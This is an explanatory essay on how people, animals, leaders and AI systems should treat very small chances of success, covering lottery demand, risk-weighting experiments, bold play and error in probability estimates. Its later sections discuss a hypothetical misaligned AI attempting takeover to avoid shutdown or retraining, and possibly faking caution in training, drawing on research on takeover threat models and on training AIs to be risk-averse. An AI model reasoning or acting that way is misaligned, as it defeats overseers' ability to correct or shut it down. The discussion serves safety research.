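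So experience alone can divide people into those who ignore a small chance and those who exaggerate it, even if everyone reasons sensibly from what they have seen. It can't explain the split in the insurance bids, because those bidders knew the odds, but it may add to the split in ordinary life. A family that spends 30 years in a house with a 1% annual chance of flooding has a 74% chance of never seeing a flood there, while a family flooded in its second year will probably think the area is much more dangerous than it is.

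In 2018, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig published a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They confirmed the gap between description and experience, though its size depended on the kind of choice. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen outcomes in nearly the right proportions. When one option was safe and the other risky, people also seemed to weight probabilities differently depending on how they had learned them.

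For a one-in-a-million chance, personal experience is almost useless. Someone who watches a thousand attempts has a 99.9% chance of seeing no success. She has to rely on descriptions or on news of other people's attempts, and the news is a biased sample because papers report on lottery winners but not on the millions who lose.

### What lottery buyers pay for

Lotteries let researchers observe many people spending real money on very small chances. In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Benjamin Lockwood, Hunt Allcott, Dmitry Taubinsky and Afras Sial studied how American buyers respond to changes in prizes and ticket prices. Sales rose with the jackpot but hardly responded to the size of the second prize.

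The weighting curve doesn't predict such indifference. In Powerball, an American lottery, a two-dollar ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of the jackpot and a 1 in 11.7 million chance of a second prize of $1 million. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the best prize gets the weight w(p), where p is its probability, and the second-best gets the increase in w when its own probability is added to p. If we extend the curve to these odds, the second prize has a weight of about 1 in 23,000. With the value function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, buyers would care a great deal about this prize, valuing their chance of it at about $11 in cash, although its expected value is less than 9 cents.

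The curve does give the jackpot the greatest boost relative to its probability, so a steeper version might come closer to the sales figures. But there are simpler explanations. Buyers may not know or care what the second prize is, since billboards advertise the jackpot. Or they may be paying to daydream about the jackpot, and a million dollars may not be enough to support the same daydream.

Comparing how people value a first and second ticket could separate the daydream explanation from the weighting curve. A second ticket doubles the chance of winning but probably adds little to the daydream, so someone who buys for the daydream should usually stop at one. On the weighting curve, doubling a tiny chance multiplies its weight by about 1.5, so the second ticket is worth roughly half as much as the first, and a buyer following the curve would often want several.

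Lockwood and his colleagues also surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans. People who were worse with numbers or statistical reasoning tended to spend somewhat more on lotteries, but these and other signs of bias explained only a small share of the differences in spending. Misunderstanding the odds is probably not the main reason people buy tickets. People who buy them for the daydream aren't really acting on a negligible chance of winning.

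### A taste for risk or trouble with the sum?

People may overweight small chances because they like having a small chance of a large gain. They may also do so because gambles are hard to value, and people who aren't sure what a gamble is worth give an answer somewhere in the middle.

In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Enke and Graeber found evidence for the second explanation. They measured how unsure people were about which decision was best for them. The less sure people were, the less their decisions changed with the probabilities, and the closer those decisions stayed to an intermediate option. They give the example of Barack Obama, whose intelligence officers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at between 30% and 95%. Obama called it a coin flip, which was a way of saying that he didn't know.

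Suppose someone averages the stated probability with 50%, giving the stated probability nine times as much weight. She will treat a 1% chance as 5.9%, close to the 5.5% on Tversky and Kahneman's curve. But she will also treat a one-in-a-million chance as just over 5%, which is even less believable than the curve's value. This pull towards 50% may therefore explain how people respond to a chance of 1% or 10%, but at much longer odds they must be doing something else, and rounding down to zero is an obvious candidate.

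In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested the idea by removing the risk. Participants saw a set of 100 boxes. In one example, ten held $25 each and the rest were empty. In the lottery version, participants would receive the contents of one random box. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. A person could reasonably value the lottery at more or less than $2.50, depending on her attitude to risk, but valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

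The participants made that mistake in a familiar pattern. They overvalued mirrors of lotteries with a small chance of a gain, undervalued mirrors of lotteries with a large chance, and did the opposite when the boxes held losses. The pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and people who showed it more strongly in one tended to show it more strongly in the other (a correlation of 0.62). In a separate test on university students, with stakes five times as high, the pattern was weaker in both, and 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a preference about risk is a mistake people make because valuing a gamble properly takes effort.

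Uri Simonsohn disputed this on the research blog Data Colada, drawing on a reanalysis with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. They found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants also valued some worse gamble above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

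Confused people can produce the pattern without having any view about probability. A mirror worth $2.50 is near the bottom of a scale that runs up to $25, so someone who answers at random will usually overvalue it, and will usually undervalue a mirror worth $22.50. This could also explain the correlation, since a person who answers carelessly about mirrors will probably do the same with lotteries.

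In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. He also shows that his critics' result depends on using the median. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the mean valuation of the mirrors was wrong in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries were still correlated.

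The average doesn't settle the question either. On a scale from $0 to $25, someone valuing a $2.50 mirror has nine times as much room to go too high as too low, so even a few careless answers will push the average up. Both sides have shown that many people value a mirror correctly and that those who get it wrong mostly err in the same direction. This pattern could come from a shared way of simplifying hard problems, as Oprea believes, or from inattention and a lopsided scale.

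Asking people to choose between two options avoids the problem with the scale, because random answers then split fifty-fifty. Data Colada reports that Wu ran such an experiment and found that, with lotteries, people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, while mirrors showed no such difference. But only about half of the people took a 10% chance of a prize over its expected value in cash, which is weak evidence that people overweight a 10% chance.

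*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) also used choices between two options, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In the main experiment, participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was a dollar above or below the gamble's expected value. Participants took the sure amount 74% of the time, while a risk-neutral person would have taken it 50% of the time. When the researchers multiplied both options' chances of paying by 0.2, the share choosing the safer option fell by 15 percentage points.

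In matching tasks without risk, participants who understood that there was no risk showed both patterns much more weakly. Bernheim and colleagues attribute what remained to causes that do not imply mistakes in the risky choices. These results count against Oprea's argument, but Bernheim and colleagues were studying caution over small stakes and the effect of scaling down the odds, and did not estimate a weighting curve. Their smallest chance of winning in a choice against a sure amount was 10%, the same as in Oprea's experiment. A chance of one in a million is much harder to grasp than one in ten, so complexity could matter much more for real long shots than in these experiments.

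Wakker (2025) argues in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* that the two explanations were never rivals. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general facts about perception, and they said in 1979 that people who behave as it describes would make choices they could not defend. If gambles are complex, their complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do. Oprea, in a reply to Data Colada, also denies rejecting prospect theory as a description of behaviour. On either view, the student who values a 1% chance of $200 at $10 gives no one else a good reason to do the same, and she might well change her answer if someone worked through the calculation with her.

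## Does an agent with little to lose take almost any chance?

Someone who gives small chances too much weight will take long shots that she would turn down if she calculated correctly. But even an agent who calculates correctly may take almost any long shot if failing would leave her no worse off.

A student who has no idea how to answer a one-mark exam question gets zero if she leaves it blank and zero if she guesses wrong. Failing leaves her no worse off than not trying, so p* is zero. She should guess even if the answer is a whole number between one and a million and she has to pick at random. The prize is only one mark, so its size can't justify the attempt.

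If the examiner takes off a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, p* rises to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%, so a blind guess on a question with five options breaks even on average.

Even without a penalty, guessing takes a few seconds. If the student could use them to gain an average of a thousandth of a mark elsewhere, p* is one in a thousand and the one-in-a-million guess is a mistake. Having little to lose is therefore a much weaker reason to take a long shot than having nothing to lose. A one-in-a-million chance is worth taking only if the agent would lose less by failing than about a millionth of what it would gain by succeeding.

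People in desperate situations usually still have something to lose. Suppose a patient has six months to live, and an operation would give her twenty years if it worked but kill her immediately if it failed. If she values every month equally, p*, the break-even chance of success, is 0.5 ÷ 20, or 2.5%. She should accept odds that a healthy person would refuse, but she should still refuse an operation with a one in a million chance of success.

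### Bold play

Suppose a traveller in a casino has $20 and needs $40 for the last bus home. Nothing else matters to her tonight, so $39 is no better than nothing and $1,000 is no better than $40. This is threshold utility. If reaching $40 has a utility of 1 and falling short has a utility of 0, her expected utility is her chance of getting home.

She will certainly miss the bus if she doesn't play, so p* is zero and she should gamble even though the casino's odds are bad. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, and a winning bet on red pays even money. She gets home 47% of the time if she stakes all $20 on red, but only about 11% of the time if she stakes $1 at a time until she has either $40 or nothing.

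Either way she ends with $40 or nothing, so her chance of success is the average amount she ends with divided by $40. The casino keeps an average of 5.3 cents of every dollar she stakes, so she does best by staking as few dollars as possible. A single $20 bet loses her $1.05 on average, which leaves $18.95 and gives her a 47% chance of success. The cautious method takes about 298 bets on average and loses her $15.66, which leaves $4.34 and gives her an 11% chance.

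In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when a gambler can make only even-money bets that she is more likely to lose than win, no strategy is more likely to reach a fixed target than bold play. A bold player stakes everything she has or, if less would be enough, just the amount she needs to reach the target.

The further away the target is, the more bold play helps. A gambler with $1 who needs $1,024 and stakes everything each time must win ten bets in a row, which she will do about once in 1,760 attempts. If she staked $1 at a time, her chance would be less than 1 in 10^47.

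If the casino accepts bets of any size, the traveller can do slightly better with a series of long shots. A bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, so 58 cents is enough to win the $20 she needs. If she loses, she raises her next stake just enough that a win would still bring her to $40. She gets home about 48% of the time, because she often wins before she has staked the whole $20.

The advice reverses when the odds are in her favour. If she won 51% of her bets, staking everything at once would get her home 51% of the time, while staking $1 at a time would get her home 69% of the time. Although threshold utility makes an agent reckless below the target, it makes her extremely timid once she has reached it. When she has her $40, she should refuse every further bet, including one with a 99% chance of a million dollars and a 1% chance of losing her fare.

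Few real targets are this all-or-nothing. The gambler who needs $1,024 might get a small benefit from keeping her last dollar. If that benefit is worth a thousandth as much to her as reaching the target, p* is 1 in 1,000. Bold play gives her only a 1 in 1,760 chance of reaching the target, so she should not play.

### Hungry animals

A small bird that hasn't eaten enough by nightfall may starve before morning, so it has something close to threshold utility over food. Thomas Caraco and his colleagues tested whether hunger changes a bird's attitude to risk by offering yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of sparrow, a choice between two feeders. As *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes it, one feeder always gave the same number of seeds and the other gave a varying number with the same average. Birds that were getting more than enough energy preferred the constant feeder, and birds that were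 running short preferred the variable one. *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* credits the experiment as the first evidence of this effect.

David Stephens turned this into the energy-budget rule, under which an animal should avoid risk if it can expect to meet its needs and seek risk if it can't. To see why, suppose a bird needs 100 seeds to survive the night, and the number it eats in a day follows a bell curve. The standard deviation, which measures how widely that number varies, is 5 seeds at the constant site and 20 at the variable one.

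| Average total for the day | Chance of survival, constant site | Chance of survival, variable site |
|---|---|---|
| 110 seeds | 98% | 69% |
| 90 seeds | 2% | 31% |
| 70 seeds | 1 in a billion | 7% |
| 10 seeds | effectively zero | 1 in 300,000 |

A bird that expects 110 seeds should choose the constant site, and the other birds should choose the variable one. But choosing correctly saves only one in 300,000 of the birds that expect 10 seeds. Natural selection could hardly maintain a preference with so small a benefit, so there is little reason to expect starving animals to show it. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* reports a similar conclusion from Lim and colleagues, who argue that the rule is too simple and that animals should become indifferent to risk when their energy budget is very low or very high. If this is right, hunger should push an animal towards risk most strongly when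 the gamble has a fair chance of saving it.

Later experiments have given the rule little support. In 2013, Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed three decades of work and were sceptical that the rule predicts what animals do. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* also finds only weak support for it in an extensive literature, and suggests an animal's biological age as part of the explanation instead.

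The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* partly fit the rule, because scarcity removed their dislike of risk but did not make them seek it. They travelled between patches of food, some with steady rewards and some with variable rewards of the same average size. They spent less time in the variable patches when the journey was short, and food therefore plentiful, but equal time in both kinds when the journey was long.

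Even with strong support for the rule, we would learn little about how animals treat negligible chances. In the junco and rat experiments, the risky option gave as much food on average as the safe one. If an animal accepted less food on average to take a long shot, because nothing else could save it, that would be much better evidence that threshold utility governs its choices.

### Leaders who are losing a war

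Political scientists have used the same reasoning to explain why some governments fight on when they are probably going to lose. George Downs and David Rocke set out a formal model in 1994. A leader who ends a failing war on bad terms is likely to lose office. If he fights on and loses more badly, he also loses office, so the worse defeat doesn't increase his penalty. Victory might save him, so he may continue with very little hope of winning, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

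The leader's break-even probability can differ greatly from his country's. Suppose that, on some scale of national welfare, settling now would leave the country 10 points worse off, fighting on and losing would leave it 40 worse off, and winning would leave it 10 better off. The country's p* is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. If the leader will go to prison after either a settlement or a defeat, his own p* is zero, because the additional harm from a defeat would fall on other people. He would fight on with a 5% chance of victory, although a government that cared only about the country would settle.

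Hein Goemans looked for this pattern in *War and Punishment* (2000). He argued that leaders of regimes that are neither democratic nor thoroughly repressive risk prison, exile or death after even a moderate defeat. He therefore expected them to hold out when a war went badly, while leaders of democracies and harsh dictatorships would lower their demands. His main example of holding out was Germany in the First World War.

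That example also shows how hard it is to tell desperation from optimism. In December 1916, the head of Germany's naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, promised that unrestricted submarine warfare would force Britain to make peace within five months. If the government believed him, it thought it had a good chance, and its decision to go ahead is weak evidence of what leaders do when they think their chance is negligible. Major wars are also rare and differ in many ways, so comparing regimes can't easily isolate the effect of punishment.

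If the theory is right, enemies can shorten a war by giving the losing leader something to lose. If he values an offer of safe exile half as much as staying in power, and would forfeit it by fighting on and losing, then his p*, the chance of winning above which he would fight on, rises from zero to 50%.

### An AI facing shutdown

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence in Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs. They imagine a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, that wants to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, or rebels and fails, its developers will soon modify it or shut it down. It therefore makes almost no paperclips unless it rebels and succeeds, so p* is close to zero.

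In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith assumes that an AI making a rational attempt to seize world power must see at least some realistic chance of success. This doesn't follow from rationality alone, because an AI with nothing to lose could rationally try at odds of one in a million, just as the student could rationally guess. The assumption is reasonable only if the AI gives up something by trying or suffers something by failing.

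Carlsmith's own framework helps identify what that might be. Besides the AI's estimate of its chances, he lists four things that affect its incentives, and each changes a utility in the break-even formula. How satisfied the AI would be with its best peaceful option is u(no attempt). How bad it considers a failed takeover affects u(failure). How much it values the world it would control and how much it dislikes what it must do to get there, such as lying or killing, both affect u(success).

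A dislike of the means can keep p* above zero even when the AI expects to be shut down anyway. Suppose an AI values success at 1 and both shutdown and failure at 0. If the lies it would have to tell lower its payoff by 0.01 whether or not the plan works, p* becomes 1%. So a fairly weak aversion to lying would rule out any attempt with a negligible chance of success.

Carlsmith thinks that earlier arguments for expecting AI takeover mostly skipped these calculations because they assumed an AI so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed. In Nick Bostrom's example, an AI that must make a single paperclip takes over the world to make sure it has done so. Carlsmith notes that this plan would look much less appealing if it carried even a 1% risk that someone would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip. The AI already has what it wants, so it has a lot to lose and hardly anything to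 gain.

A commenter on Carlsmith's post goes further and argues that violent takeover might be a bad choice even for an AI that would probably succeed. War is expensive, and humans and other AIs would have strong reasons to resist. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them. The commenter adds that the advantage of takeover over compromise may shrink as takeover becomes easier.

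This objection depends on the AI being free to earn money and spend it as it likes. If its developers would retrain it as soon as they noticed what it was buying, it could not lawfully get what it wants and would be in the position that Thornley and MacAskill describe. Another commenter expects the peaceful options to be worth almost nothing to such an AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. The two commenters could both accept the break-even formula and still disagree about whether to expect a rebellion, because they disagree about u(no attempt).

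An AI facing shutdown may also have more to lose than it first appears. It may care what other copies of itself achieve, and a failed rebellion could lead its developers to inspect or delete those copies too. An AI that isn't facing immediate shutdown may gain more by waiting for a better chance.

### Paying an AI not to try

Thornley and MacAskill propose raising u(no attempt) by paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money, subject to some checks, on whatever they value. Because the payment has to compete with what an AI could gain by rebelling, they also want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources.

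They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, which is the bounded function 1 − exp(−aw) behind the $394 offer from earlier. With w in dollars and a at 0.01, control of the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1 and a failed rebellion has a utility of 0, so a 50% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x, with a 51% chance that humans actually pay, has an expected utility of

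0.51 × [1 − exp(−0.01x)]

This exceeds 0.5 when x is more than 100 × ln(0.51/0.01), or about $393, so $394 is enough. Forethought calculates that an AI that discounted future income at 10% a year would accept about 10 cents a day instead. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand 0.5 ÷ 0.51, or 98%, of everything it could seize.

Now suppose the AI has only a one in a million chance of success. The risk-neutral AI wants 0.000001 ÷ 0.51, or about two millionths of all resources. The risk-averse AI wants 100 × ln(0.51/0.509999) dollars, or about a fiftieth of a cent. If *a* were 10,000 times smaller, which would make the AI nearly risk-neutral about gambles of a thousand dollars, it would still settle for about $2.

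Even two millionths could be a lot to give the AI. In an economy that produces $100 trillion a year, it would be about $200 million a year, and if the AI hoped to control the galaxy, it would want a couple of hundred thousand stars. The AI would also have to believe that someone would hand them over, and a promise of a fiftieth of a cent is much easier to believe.

The next table gives the smallest chance of success at which each AI would rebel, for different promised payments, if it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay and values the prize for rebellion at $100 trillion.

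| Promised payment | Risk-averse AI (a = 0.01) | Risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any chance | any chance |
| 1 cent | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 quadrillion |
| $1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 trillion |
| $10 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 20 trillion |
| $394 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 billion |

Risk aversion makes no difference in the first row, because an AI that gets nothing for cooperating has nothing to lose and will take any chance. A payment of even one cent for cooperating will deter the risk-averse AI from every long shot, but no payment can raise its p* above 51%.

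The recommended function has a ceiling but no floor, so a tiny chance of a loss can outweigh any possible gain. In an appendix, Forethought considers an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. The utility of 2,000 red paperclips is about −485 million, so that chance adds about −4.9 to expected utility, while blue paperclips can never add more than 1. An AI like this would rarely gamble on seizing the world, but it might disobey a sensible instruction because of a remote danger. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints.

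Developers might also have reason to want a misaligned AI to take long shots. An attempt with a one in a million chance of success will almost certainly fail, and the failure could expose a problem that a cautious AI would keep hidden. However, an AI that acts on a one in a million chance because it has nothing to lose will also act on a one in ten chance. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying the AI to reveal its goals, which would be a safer way to get some of the same evidence.

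### Does trained caution carry over to vast stakes?

The proposal requires an AI to be risk-averse when the prize is the world, but developers can only afford to train it on small prizes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned on small prizes carries over to vast ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model with public weights, on imaginary gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each choice, a "Cooperate" option gave a better chance of a modest payment, and a riskier option gave a lower chance of a far bigger one.

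According to the abstract on the ICML conference's website, the model cooperated 2.45% of the time before training. The rate rose to 65% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked risk-averse answers. It reached 67% with tie training, which adds questions whose best options are exactly equal in utility. Direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, produced a rate of 46%. The July 2026 version of the paper reports rates of about 70%, 70% and 52% for these three methods. It also reports 39% for activation steering, in which researchers change the model's internal activity while it runs.

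The training clearly had a large effect, even with test prizes far larger than any in the training questions. But even the best versions failed to cooperate about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the risk aversion is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model would need a much lower failure rate.

The models may also have learned something narrower than risk aversion. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main training methods on two newer Qwen models and two Gemma models, then changed the form of the questions, for example by placing the decision inside a longer task or replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". Averaged over four kinds of change, the Qwen models trained on the original questions chose correctly only 46% to 57% of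 the time. When the researchers removed the list of options and asked the models to divide up a budget, the models often put all of it on the gamble.

Dhoot and colleagues also wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as though it always had that description in front of it. The best Qwen versions then scored 90% and 95% on the altered questions. On the Gemma models, the older training did as well or better, and the new method made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Training on a written description seems to transfer better than practice on one kind of question in at least some models, but developers can't yet predict which models or what else will change.

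Without special training, current models are far less cautious than Thornley and MacAskill recommend. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Qwen3 8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at stakes from $10 to $10 million, which fits its low rate of cooperation before training. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at $10 million. A model that gives up 15% would trade a 50% chance of $20 million for about $8.5 million, while the AI in Thornley and MacAskill's example would trade it for $69.

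The training experiments also don't show what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize power. The models answered questions about imaginary money, and nobody had given them a goal that the money could serve. A capable AI with goals of its own might give cautious answers during training to keep its developers from changing those goals. The sample question that Dhoot and colleagues print doesn't involve a long shot either, since the risky option succeeds 78% of the time.

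That question also states its probabilities, but an AI considering rebellion would have to estimate its own. Forethought acknowledges that training on gambles with known odds might produce an AI that is cautious at roulette but not when the odds are unclear. Caution also doesn't protect against an AI that badly overrates its chances. If it mistakes a one in a million chance for 60%, no payment it expects with 51% probability will persuade it to cooperate.

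## How can an agent know that its chance is one in a million?

An agent that mistakes a one in a million chance for a 60% chance will choose badly whatever its utility function. It only needs to know whether its chance is above or below p*, not the exact figure, but this is harder to find out when p* is smaller.

The simplest evidence is a count of past attempts. If some succeeded, the base rate gives a rough estimate of the chance. But many long shots have failed every time, and a run of failures can only set an upper limit on the chance.

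Suppose n independent attempts, each with the same chance of success p, have all failed. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Suppose an agent has failed n times in a row, and each try had the same independent chance of success, p. The 95% upper confidence limit on p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 straight failures, the chance of success could still be as high as 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million straight failures, or 8,200 years of trying once a day.

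The number of failures needed to rule out a long shot depends on p*, the chance of success above which the agent should take it. The patient with six months to live should accept her operation if its chance of success is above 2.5%. A record of 100 failures doesn't quite rule out a chance that high, but 120 would. A risk-neutral agent who can pay $100 for a chance at $1 billion would need a record of 30 million failures.

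The upper limit isn't a best estimate, since 100 failures are also what we would see if success were impossible. To get an estimate, an agent has to combine the record with her prior, which is what she believed before seeing it. If she starts out treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of 1 in 102 after 100 failures. If she was already confident that the chance was one in a million, she would still think so. An estimate of one in a million after only 100 failures therefore has to come almost entirely from the prior.

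### A hundred failures in medicine

In 1990, Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed that doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it had been useless in the last 100 cases. Doctors could draw on their own experience, their colleagues' experience or published data, and they would not have to offer a futile treatment even if the family asked for it. Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen acknowledged that such a treatment could still succeed in up to three of every 100 cases.

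A treatment that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so doctors who followed this rule would sometimes abandon treatments that occasionally save a life. In the rule's defence, no number of failures can prove that a treatment can't work, so without some cut-off, no treatment would count as futile.

Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader objected in 1992 that judgments of futility often rest on an unstated judgment about values. The break-even formula supports their objection. A 3% chance is worth taking for the patient whose break-even chance (p*) is 2.5%, while a patient who dreads weeks in intensive care might reasonably turn down a 10% chance, yet the rule applies the same cut-off to both.

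The record may also mislead. Doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw life support, and the death then counts as another failure of the treatment.

### Whose record counts?

Any count also depends on which past attempts the agent includes. Statisticians call the chosen group the reference class, and a single attempt belongs to many possible reference classes.

If an operation has failed in all of the last 100 patients with a disease, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of success is about 3%. But the next patient is under 60, and only 30 of the 100 were. For those 30, the limit is about 10%. Surgeons used the latest technique, which she would get, on only five of them, and for those five the limit is about 45%. Each step makes the cases more like hers but leaves fewer of them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics,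 but deciding which statistics are reliable takes a lot of judgment.

The choice of reference class matters even more for an attempt with no close precedent. Someone assessing positronium research could count speculative physics projects, a few of which have succeeded, or attempts to create happy lives that last for ever, none of which has. An agent who wants to make the attempt will be tempted to pick the class that favours it. A partial remedy is to estimate the chance from several plausible classes and see whether all the estimates fall on the same side of p*. If they don't, counting past cases hasn't established whether the chance is above or below p*.

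### When the calculation may be wrong

Small probabilities that people know well usually come from calculation. People can work out the 1 in 292 million chance of winning the Powerball jackpot without watching any draws. Similarly, a plan that needs six steps to go right, each with a 1 in 10 chance, has a one in a million chance overall. A few hundred trials of each step could support that figure, but it holds only if success at one step doesn't make the next any easier. If each of the last five steps has a 1 in 5 chance once the step before it has worked, the overall chance is about 1 in 31,000.

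A calculated probability is therefore only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying those two chances adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe. The overall probability is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

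Mistakes are common enough to be a practical worry. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1% to 2% of doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them. The theory behind a calculation can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

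The formula also applies when X is a success that someone hopes for. At a calculated chance of one in a billion, a risk-neutral agent should refuse to pay $100 for a shot at $1 billion, since her p* is 1 in 10 million. Once she corrects the chance to one in a million, she should pay. But the correction assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if the calculation is wrong. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 1 in 90 million and she should refuse. Ord and colleagues chose the 1 in 1,000 figure for illustration, and they admit that this term is the hardest to estimate.

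We can sometimes estimate how much a mistake in the odds could matter. Even if Powerball's published odds were wrong, a ticket wouldn't have close to a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning the jackpot. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the odds are wrong, and a ticket would be ten times as likely to win if they were, the overall chance of winning rises by less than 1%. Model error matters most when we understand so little that a mistake could change the odds by almost any amount.

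Particle colliders are the best-known test case. Before one opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long, but no one would be around to notice if it hadn't. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument for safety doesn't always mean there is danger.

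*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about the danger of black holes at a larger collider near Geneva, mentioned probabilities below 10^−40. Such a figure could be correct if the theory used to calculate it is right, but it can't be the overall probability of disaster. Even if the theory had only a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, and disaster had only a one in a trillion chance of happening in that case, the probability would be 10^−24, which is far higher than 10^−40.

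A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. The published safety case that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings gave no probability but made three arguments, each covering cases where the one before it fails. Several theories imply that small black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays already show that charged ones would be harmless. Even if that argument failed, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

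Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The two possibilities cancel out, so this reasoning doesn't make every act a gamble with the world. The same argument applies to long shots. An unknown flaw in our understanding might make an attempt succeed, but the agent also needs some reason to think that attempting is more likely to bring the prize than doing nothing.

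### The best-looking long shot

Someone looking for a long shot to back will usually compare several and choose the most promising. This creates a bias even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimates miss by a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the problem. The option that comes out on top is likely to be one whose value the analyst has overestimated, so whoever chooses it should expect disappointment. (Calculation error caught them too. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that a mistake in their simulation had made some of the paper's figures wrong, though the general pattern survived.)

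The curse can be severe for long shots because estimates of tiny probabilities are often wrong by orders of magnitude. If 1,000 projects each have a one in a million chance of success, and estimates typically miss by a factor of ten in either direction, the project with the highest estimate will seem to have a chance of about 1 in 600.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the prior, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s, and the estimate has a standard error of e, then

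adjusted value = estimate × s² / (s² + e²)

Let s be 1. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.10. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to 100 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01. Because the error grew along with the estimate, the project that seemed ten times better ends up with an adjusted estimate about a tenth as large as the other's.

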